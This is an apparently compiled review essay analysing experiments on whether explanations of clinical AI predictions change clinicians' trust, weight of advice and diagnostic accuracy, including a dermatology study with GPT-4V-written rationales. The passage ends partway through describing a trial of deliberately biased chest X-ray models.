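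A high weight of advice is good only if the model's advice is accurate. If the patient's true chance of survival was 30%, the doctor who moved from 40% to 50%, toward the model's 60%, made the estimate worse but still scores 0.5. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the disagreement. Moving from 40% to 41% when the model's estimate is 42% also scores 0.5, though such a small change would rarely affect treatment. And if half the doctors ignore the model and half adopt its figure, the average is 0.5 even though nobody compromised.

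### Trust in a chart of random values

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues gave 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. The doctors had four hours for all the records and were asked to imagine that the pandemic had left too few intensive care beds. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and returned to the record to make a final estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

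The researchers told the doctors that two AI systems with "the latest machine learning technology" would advise them, and that one would explain its estimates. In fact, both systems showed the same survival estimate, fixed in advance, and the explanation drew on a scoring formula for Covid patients. The researchers randomly chose whether a doctor saw a given patient's estimate alone or with a chart of the most influential factors, so any difference in the doctors' responses came from the chart.

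The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115) and was in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so they may have missed a smaller effect.

The advice itself clearly influenced the doctors. They kept their first estimate 30% of the time, and otherwise typically moved about halfway toward the advice. The median change was 4 percentage points, but that could matter for a borderline patient. Doctors were about equally likely to choose intensive care or palliative care when their final estimate was 51%, and they chose intensive care 95% of the time when it was 71%. On a logistic curve through those two points, raising the estimate from 51% to 55% increases the chance that a doctor chooses intensive care from 50% to about 64%.

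In February 2023, about 8 to 14 months after the sessions, the researchers asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Among those who remembered, the median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with the chart and 4 for the one without it.

According to its caption, the chart mixed real factors with fictional ones, and all its values were randomly generated, so doctors could not have learned from it how the computer had reached its estimate for a patient. The extra three points may have arisen because the mere presence of reasons made the system seem more trustworthy. Or doctors who could barely remember the charts a year later may have assumed that they must have trusted the system that gave explanations. Either way, clinicians can give a high trust rating to an explanation that contains no information, so such a rating is no evidence that an explanation is faithful or useful.

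The random values also limit what the experiment can show about behaviour. Some doctors questioned the factors in the chart and may have discounted the advice as a result. A chart with real values might have led them to follow the advice more closely.

Trust ratings still gave some indication of which doctors followed the advice, although they were a poor guide to which display made doctors follow it. Doctors who said at the end of the session that they trusted the software more had also given its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56). Their own estimates of how much the software had influenced them correlated more strongly with the weight they gave its advice (0.81).

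### When explanations moved people

The experiment on blood for chest surgery by Hur and colleagues, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), found a much larger effect. Each of the 63 clinicians made decisions before and after seeing the model's advice in all three formats. The average weight of advice was about 0.50 for the result alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart and 0.73 with a clinical interpretation added to the chart. It rose in every group, but by very different amounts:

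| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (in earlier training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The senior doctors gave the bare result the least weight and shifted the most when they were given reasons, but there were only 11 of them. The differences between formats were not significant among the 9 fellows or the 20 people from surgical departments, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that explanations don't affect them.

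The surgical departments also show a gap between ratings and behaviour. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 25 with the result alone to 29 with SHAP and 31 with the interpretation, and their satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18 to 26 to 31. Both increases were highly significant. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the explanations worked as well on surgeons as on clinicians in other departments.

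This experiment measured acceptance of the advice, not whether the resulting decisions were right. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, which is what the patient needs, but the model suggests four. With a weight of advice of 0.50, the surgeon orders three units. With the better-explained advice, the weight is 0.73 and the surgeon orders nearly three and a half, so the better explanation leads to more harm.

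It's also unclear why the clinical interpretation was so persuasive. It may have made clinicians trust the model, or it may have reminded them of a medical reason to order blood that they would have accepted from anyone. The interpretation always came with a SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone.

In an earlier experiment, an explanation also changed how far people followed a model, but not how much they said they trusted it. For *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited 28 health workers online, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each read the past diagnoses of two patients and estimated the chance that each patient would soon have a heart attack. Doctor AI, a neural network from 2016, then predicted a heart attack for both. One prediction came alone, and the other came with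 coloured marks on the diagnoses that had influenced it most, marks for missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and a short written summary.

The median weight of advice was 0 for the bare prediction and 0.31 for the explained one (p = 0.002), so at least half the participants ignored the bare prediction. With the explanation, someone with an initial estimate of 40% would typically have raised it to about 59%.

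Yet participants did not report significantly more trust in the system that gave explanations, more confidence in their estimates or a stronger intention to use it. Many were unhappy with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found the process "lengthy and arduous". Panigutti and colleagues point out that the explanation influenced people who thought poorly of it, and suggest that this could be a form of automation bias.

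This experiment can't test that suggestion because it used only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so moving towards the advice always meant moving towards the right answer. The figures would have been the same even if the explanation also made people just as likely to follow false predictions.

### When explanations added nothing

The largest of these experiments found that AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no further difference. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested 86 intensive care doctors on cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour.

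Each doctor treated some patients using the record alone. For other patients, they also saw the range of doses other doctors had given in similar cases, a dose suggested by AI Clinician, or that suggestion with an explanation. AI Clinician was trained on the records of 17,083 patients. Nobody knows the right dose in sepsis, so the researchers measured how far the doses differed from the doses doctors gave the same patient without advice.

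The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on average, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml. For the vasopressor, the two shifts were the same. Information about other doctors' doses shifted the fluid by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. (The measure counts differences in either direction, so some of each figure is ordinary disagreement between doctors.)

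AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and has a recommended dose for each. The display explained a recommendation by listing the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This explanation was weak because a doctor could learn from it why the patient belonged in the group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible.

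Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained suggestions, and neither their general attitude to AI nor their years of experience reliably predicted how closely they followed it. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using clinicians' own reports to evaluate explanations. Each doctor probably saw only about three explained suggestions, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. Since doctors may not know what influenced them, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues later recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

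Doctors also respond to this kind of advice in more realistic conditions. In a physical simulation, they changed a dose of fluid or vasopressor in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025).

More explanation can reduce clinicians' agreement with a model. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images alone, then four sets of ten with a neural network that was right 81% of the time. In the first of these four sets, the network gave only a diagnosis. The second set added a probability for each diagnosis, the third added an outline of the suspected tumour, and the fourth added separate outlines for high and low confidence.

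Clinicians rated their trust and agreement for every image on a five-point scale. No added layer changed trust significantly. With the fullest display, agreement was 0.15 points lower than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.048). Clinicians also took longer and found the suggestions harder to understand. Because the clinicians were also less accurate with this display, their lower agreement was probably not healthy scepticism.

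This is weak evidence that explanations backfire. Everyone saw the displays in the same order and had judged 40 images before reaching the most detailed one, so they may have been tired or may have noticed the network making mistakes. The result for agreement was barely significant, in an analysis with 18 such comparisons.

Clinicians rated the network's accuracy 0.32 points lower when probabilities were added. This may have been reasonable, because the word "malignant" looks equally certain whether the network puts the probability at 51% or 99%, and a clinician who sees 51% should trust that diagnosis less.

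Rezaeian and colleagues also found a strong correlation, 0.85, between trust and agreement. Clinicians reported both on sliders for the same image, so the correlation does not show that trust predicts behaviour. The relationship was much weaker in the experiments that compared a rating with a separate estimate or dose.

### What trust ratings measure

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed the research published up to March 2023. Out of 778 articles, they found only ten that had measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies and did not change in three, and in two it could go either way depending on the explanation. (One of the three had only two physicians, and the reviewers elsewhere call it inconclusive.)

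Most studies found that explanations increase trust, but all five of these relied on clinicians' own reports, some of which are hard to interpret. In the largest, which included 295 doctors in Taiwan, those who found AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This is a correlation between two opinions, and doctors who like AI may well hold both. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. By contrast, when Gaube and colleagues showed 223 doctors X-rays with and without annotations, the annotations had little or no effect on trust.

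The two mixed studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, show more about how explanations fail. Some doctors and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs skipped explanations they found long, redundant or irrelevant. Others looked at explanations only to confirm what they already thought. In the second study, participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot incorrect recommendations.

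Some questionnaires use leading statements about trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists statements that researchers have asked clinicians to rate, including "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A clinician who trusts the system for some other reason has no good way to respond. Similarly, *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP report on heart rhythms "increases trust". They all saw the same reports and nobody judged the predictions without them, so the figure shows what cardiologists believe about explanations but not whether their trust increased.

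The format of an explanation also affects trust ratings. In the QCancer experiment by Rago and colleagues, trust ratings followed much the same pattern as ratings of understanding, with Occlusion-1 rated higher than SHAP mainly when it was presented as text.

When asked what earns their trust, clinicians don't always put explanations first. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability. They still wanted explanations, but as a tool for their work. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians judged AI tools in three scenarios. They considered the triage tool less explainable than the other two but not significantly less trustworthy, though the study could detect only large differences. Intensive care staff likewise told Rahman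 and colleagues that an accurate alert mattered more to them than an accurate explanation.

Using explanations may change these opinions, at least for some staff. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), physicians considered explanations more important after using them on several cases, while nurses' opinions stayed the same.

### Why the experiments disagree

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation influence the weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The claim about weight is too strong, since two of the five experiments found no detectable effect on it and a third found slightly less agreement:

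| Experiment | Effect of explanations on ratings | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues | More trust, recalled months later | No significant difference |
| Hur and colleagues | More trust | More weight on the advice |
| Panigutti and colleagues | No significant difference in trust | More weight on the advice |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Trust not compared; usefulness rated low | No further shift in dose |
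| Rezaeian and colleagues | No significant difference in trust | Slightly less agreement with the fullest display |

The content of the explanations is probably the best single reason for the differences. Laxar's chart had random values and Nagendran's list didn't justify the dose, and neither moved clinicians further than the advice alone. Panigutti's display pointed to particular diagnoses in the patient's history, and Hur's clinical interpretation was closer to what a colleague might say. The Hur experiment supports this reading most strongly, because it changed only the explanation and kept the same clinicians and type of decision. The breast images fit less well, since the outline of a tumour is certainly relevant. But a radiologist can already see the image, so an outline may add little except another chance to notice a mistake.

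Some evidence also goes against this reading. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards an AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. If that holds for clinicians, any explanation that looks like a reason may make them follow a model more closely.

The task may matter as well. Panigutti's participants considered two patients, while Laxar's doctors had 59 and a deadline. Nagendran's doctors took 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, so many of them may barely have read it. But hurry can't be the only factor, because the weight Laxar's doctors gave the advice didn't change as they sped up from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last.

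The kind of advice could also explain part of the conflict. Doctor AI predicted that the patient would have a heart attack, which the researchers treated as a risk estimate of 100%. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% can't easily compromise with a yes-or-no prediction, and may ignore it unless there is a reason to believe it. A survival estimate of 60% is easier to use without an explanation, because a doctor can choose a number between it and their own estimate, as Laxar's doctors often did. No experiment has tested this by giving the same clinicians both kinds of advice.

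A ceiling effect, where unexplained advice has already persuaded everyone who can be persuaded, is less convincing as a general explanation. It might apply to the sepsis doses, but Laxar's doctors gave the unexplained estimate a weight of only 0.35, which left plenty of room for an increase. Hur's clinicians started higher, at about 0.50, and still went on to give the advice more weight.

Stated trust and behaviour can differ because the two measures usually cover different things. A trust questionnaire measures someone's overall opinion of a system, often after the last case, while the weight of advice measures how far they moved towards one estimate for one patient. A doctor can reasonably have a low opinion of a system and still move towards its figure when unsure, or think highly of it and ignore it when the patient's condition is obvious. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a study of sales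 forecasts in which SHAP made people rely more on the model without raising their stated trust, the same pattern as in Panigutti's study.

Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, so they measured trust in an unfamiliar system. Rahman and colleagues distinguish this initial trust, which depends on how useful a tool seems, from the trust that develops as staff learn how useful it is. After a few months on the ward, the nurse will know what happened to many patients with a red 32%. That experience could easily affect the nurse's trust more than the list of factors does. Ahn and colleagues, cited by Rezaeian and colleagues, found that telling people whether the model had been right affected their trust more strongly and reliably than explaining its predictions.

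## Do explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate?

If the ward model assesses patients more accurately than the nurse, she will make better decisions on average by moving towards its advice, even if she doesn't know how it works. An explanation can improve her decisions further by helping her accept good advice she would have rejected, or reject bad advice she would have accepted. The fair comparison is again between the prediction with an explanation and the prediction alone, rather than no AI.

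### Most of the gain comes from the prediction

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2023) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read brain scans of 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Between October 2021 and February 2022, the surgeons judged whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They assessed each patient first alone, then after seeing a convolutional network's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making the heat map and chose SmoothGrad, which scored best for faithfulness.

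The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% with the network's prediction, a clear improvement (p = 0.002). It was 88.5% when they also had the heat map, but that further increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The network was right on 88% of these patients, so the surgeons would have done about as well by copying its predictions.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a different kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images by eye, which is not how they normally do it. The model compares parts of an image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation shows the matching images with heat maps, to indicate, for example, that a fetus looks like an earlier one of 30 weeks. The clinicians'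 average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the prediction, and 14.3 with both the prediction and the explanation. The improvement from adding the prediction was significant, but the further improvement from adding the explanation was not (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days.

In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 optometrists to decide which patients needed an urgent referral for glaucoma. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, and adding explanations did not improve on that. The model was right 80% of the time, so they were still rejecting a lot of good advice. Explanations did bring their referrals closer to the model's, which should have improved their accuracy because the model was much more accurate than they were. But after-the-fact explanations also made them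 follow more of its wrong recommendations.

### Thirteen changed decisions

The heat map's poor result in the glioma study was not due to surgeons having no room to improve. Jin and colleagues report that the surgeon working alone was right in 626 of the 759 decisions, and that the network was right in 94 of the decisions the surgeon got wrong. A surgeon who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the network's would therefore have been right 720 times, or 95% of the time.

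After seeing the network's prediction, surgeons changed 44 decisions, always to agree with it, and 36 of these changes were correct. After seeing the heat map, they made 13 more changes, of which nine were correct and four were wrong. In the 89 decisions where the network was wrong, surgeons were right 50 times on their own, 42 times after seeing the prediction and 43 times after seeing the heat map.

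(These counts also shrink the benefit of the prediction a little. Six surgeons stopped early, some after two patients, and the published averages give them as much weight as everyone else. If every decision counts equally, accuracy went from 82.5% to 86.2% and then to 86.8%.)

The 13 changes are better evidence against the heat map than the p-value of 0.35, which might just mean that the study was too small. They show that the surgeons almost always kept their answers after looking at the maps. The design could have exaggerated this, since a surgeon who has already answered twice may not want to give a different answer the third time. It could also have overstated the heat map's benefit, because some of the nine corrections may have come simply from looking again, and nobody took a third look at the scans without a heat map for comparison.

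Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they did not describe clinical features or give reasons. This is plausible, since a neurosurgeon can already see where the tumour is and needs to know which of its features suggest one grade rather than another.

### An average of zero can hide large effects

In Nicolson's study, some readers improved with explanations and others got worse. One reader's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. In their comments, some readers said the explanations helped them estimate, while others found them confusing or noticed that the model did not judge images as a clinician would.

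No characteristic known beforehand, including age and experience, predicted which readers would benefit. Improvement was related only to whether readers said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). This conflicts with the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' ratings of usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Because the study tested many characteristics in just ten readers, the correlation might not replicate. Even if it does, a hospital couldn't use it to decide in advance who should see explanations.

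The readers were slightly more confident in their estimates with explanations than with predictions alone. But their average comfort with the idea of using such a model at work fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

The effects of explanations can also cancel out across cases. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with only a prediction and others with one of three kinds of explanation. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice (such as a sound explanation of a correct finding) and did harm when it didn't (such as a convincing explanation of a wrong one). A study that reported only the average across these cases could find no effect, even though explanations were changing many decisions.

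### When explanations did help

The best counterexample is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists told melanomas from harmless moles, once with AI predictions alone and once with explanations added. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The benefit was uneven here too, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

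These explanations were much closer to what Jin and colleagues found missing, because the researchers had designed them to be specific to the field and to resemble dermatologists' own. That can't fully explain the result, though. An earlier test of such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), also assessed accuracy, but its abstract reports an advantage over ordinary AI only in trust and confidence.

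Explanations may also help people who are less expert at the task. In a 2023 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image. According to Nicolson and colleagues, the radiologists did not improve significantly with the marks, but physicians from other fields could benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* names internal medicine and emergency medicine as the fields with most to gain. A mark may alert an emergency doctor to a faint shadow that a radiologist would usually have seen already.

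But all the advice in this experiment was correct, as it was in Panigutti's, so the results can't show whether the marks helped non-radiologists see the disease or only made them more willing to agree with the advice.

### Lay people with a persuasive explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested people with and without medical training, and included cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Participants each saw one of four displays, assigned at random. One showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. The other three added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale.

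GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can process images, wrote the rationales for diagnoses made by a separate network. It had to justify whatever the network predicted, so its rationales supported the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The network, a vision transformer, was right about exactly ten of the 12 for each person. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display:

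| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays fall in the same order in every column. Those that helped people most when the model was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, as we'd expect if explanations mainly made people follow the model. When the model was wrong, the written rationale lowered accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays.

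The last column depends on the model being right five times out of six. If people responded in the same way to a worse model, the rationale would lose its advantage over the bare prediction once the model's accuracy fell to about 58%. At that accuracy, every display would leave people worse off than having no AI, since each breaks even at 61% to 63%. So for any model good enough to be worth showing to the public, these figures favour the persuasive rationale on average, although people whose moles the model gets wrong do worse with it.

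The rationales rarely contained anything made up, and usually applied real criteria to faint or ambiguous features. In one case the network misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone without medical training can see in the photograph that this is roughly true, but may not know that many harmless moles are lopsided. Even rationales that dermatologists had rated as poor persuaded people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did, at least when the prediction was right.

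### Physicians with the same displays

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each, without a list of options or any information about the patient. The network, a DenseNet-121, was right about 79% of the time on average. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

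AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest for physicians who saw only the prediction (25.8 points) and smallest for those who saw the written rationale (17.7 points). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a news report on the published version, gives the same figures for these two groups. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, restates this as a finding that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction".

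On average, physicians did 8.1 points worse with the rationale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27; 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Only about 38 physicians saw each display. The result is reasonable evidence that the rationale did not help these physicians much, but weak evidence that it made their decisions worse.

The rationale's one advantage was that physicians who saw it were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could be useful in practice, since a doctor who is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

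### Did the physicians resist bad advice?

Wrong predictions sharply lowered the public's accuracy but barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' training protected them. In Zewe's article, Xu adds that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

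This may be right, but the physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen, however readily they followed bad advice, because bad advice can lower accuracy only on cases a physician would otherwise get right. Each physician saw two or three cases that the model got wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have been right on about 0.3 of those cases on their own. Across all 153 physicians, bad advice could therefore have spoiled about 44 correct answers, or 11 for each display. Members of the public each saw two such cases and would have been right on about 1.4 of them.

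Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the model suggests psoriasis, and the rash is actually a skin lymphoma. If the physician switches to psoriasis, they have followed bad advice, but their score is still zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would be a fairer test. The data for this should exist, since physicians typed their answers.

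Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from task difficulty by giving the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the model was right. But this definition has the same weakness. Someone who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would still have about a three in four chance of missing every case that the model missed, and so could easily count as deferential. A member of the public who ignored the model on the easier task would have only about a 9% chance of missing both of the cases that the model got wrong.

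The researchers classed people as deferential if they missed every case on which the model failed, so students who knew less about skin disease could look more deferential without following the model any more closely. The researchers adjusted for expertise in skin conditions, which should remove part of this problem. The definition also partly explains their finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any AI advice, because people who know the right answers are less likely to miss all of those cases.

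The physicians' response to good advice is better evidence of their caution. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the network's 79%, so they clearly weren't copying it. But the share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Many of them apparently added the model's suggestion to their list without putting it first. That would be sensible with an unreliable model, but this one was usually right, so they would have made many more correct first diagnoses by ranking its suggestion first.

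### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Half the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis straight away, then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden, so that everyone made two decisions.

Once everyone had seen the same information, the order made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy differed by about half a point among the public and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. Yet Xu and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that showing AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and they call their results clear evidence for letting the clinician decide first.

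They base this mostly on the share of deferential participants. Among the public, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that saw written rationales. Each combination of display and order had about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

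Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see any advice is still sensible, because it takes little effort and at least leaves a record of what they thought, but the evidence for it here is thin. The order may matter more for interpreting other experiments. Jin's surgeons and Laxar's intensive care doctors had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a nurse sees the red 32% on her list before she reaches the patient's bed. If people do resist advice more after committing themselves, these experiments understate how much a score or its explanation would influence her.

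### The cost in time

Explanations take time to read even when they don't improve accuracy. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), the preprint of the study by Gomez and colleagues, reports that optometrists decided 20% faster with a prediction alone than without AI. With either kind of explanation, they were only about 6% faster, so reading the explanation used up most of the time the prediction had saved.

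Nicolson's readers took 17.2 seconds per image with predictions and 19.6 with explanations, a difference that was not significant. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) also examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' speed and accuracy in both diagnosis and treatment. A few seconds hardly matter for one patient, but they could add up in a screening clinic, which may have hundreds of patients in a week.

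### How many readers would it take?

Most of these studies are too small to detect the benefit that explanations might plausibly have. The 2.8-point gain in the melanoma study was 0.29 times the standard deviation of individual dermatologists' changes. If that is the true size of the effect, a study of ten readers would have only about a one in eight chance of finding a significant result, and a study of 25 readers would have less than a three in ten chance. Researchers would need about 95 readers for a four in five chance.

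Most studies are too small to reliably detect a small benefit. In the survey of 31 evaluations by Gambetti and colleagues, the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of medical images, and the median was ten. A null result from a study of that size is very weak evidence that explanations don't help. The explanations in Nicolson's study, for example, might have helped slightly without the study detecting it. Its statistical test also treated the two stages as if different people had taken part, which makes a small, consistent improvement harder to detect.

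Small studies can also overstate a benefit. With ten readers who vary as much as those dermatologists did, the average gain must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 2.8 points, every ten-reader study that finds a significant benefit will report at least two and a half times the true gain. If journals also prefer positive results, most published results from studies this small will be overstated.

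### What the reviews count

Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. They classified 23 of them (68%) as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. At face value, these results strongly support the use of explanations.

The reviewers accepted studies that compared explained predictions with no AI, as well as studies that compared them with unexplained predictions. Comparing with no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Suppose that in each of ten studies, the prediction raises accuracy by 5 points and the explanation adds nothing. If all ten compare the explained prediction with no AI, a reviewer who accepts that comparison will record ten successes for explanations.

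The glioma study seems to be an example of this. Ud Din and colleagues list its rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance "that included SmoothGrad explanations" among the positive effects. Nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, and they correctly report elsewhere in the review that the explanations brought no significant further improvement. Reclassifying this study would only lower the count from 23 to 22, but we can't tell from the count how many of the other 22 have the same problem.

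Paper titles can mislead in the same way. The glaucoma preprint's title says that explainable AI "enhances" referrals, but the improvement was over optometrists working without AI. The published version has a new title, and its abstract says that explanations did not improve performance.

Counting studies also gives one with five readers the same weight as one with 76. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they had so few clinicians, and only eight at low risk. They describe what happened to clinicians' diagnoses in three of those eight. One is the glioma study, and another is the breast imaging experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, in which the most detailed display made clinicians less accurate. In the third, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

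## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

An explanation that adds little to average accuracy might still be worth showing if it stopped clinicians from following the model's worst mistakes. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, break this argument into steps: a doctor receives unsafe advice with reasons for it, notices a flaw in the reasons, and therefore rejects the advice. But the reasons may look sound even though the advice is bad, or the doctor may never look at them, may miss the flaw, or may see it and follow the advice anyway.

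The heat maps in Jin's study did almost nothing to help neurosurgeons notice the network's errors, but nobody had made sure that those errors would be visible in the maps.

### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a deliberate flaw in a model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they read the history and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

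The clinicians judged two patients without AI and then six with a model that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. For three of the six, all the scores came from a standard model. For the other three, one score was systematically biased, and nobody told the clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps and 231 to see only the scores.

The trial's registration, copied on the trial-listing site Syfrah, describes three biased models, and each clinician saw one of them. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia. Another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high score for heart failure. The third gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Grad-CAM heat maps appeared only for scores above 50, so they could help clinicians spot a false alarm but not a missed disease.

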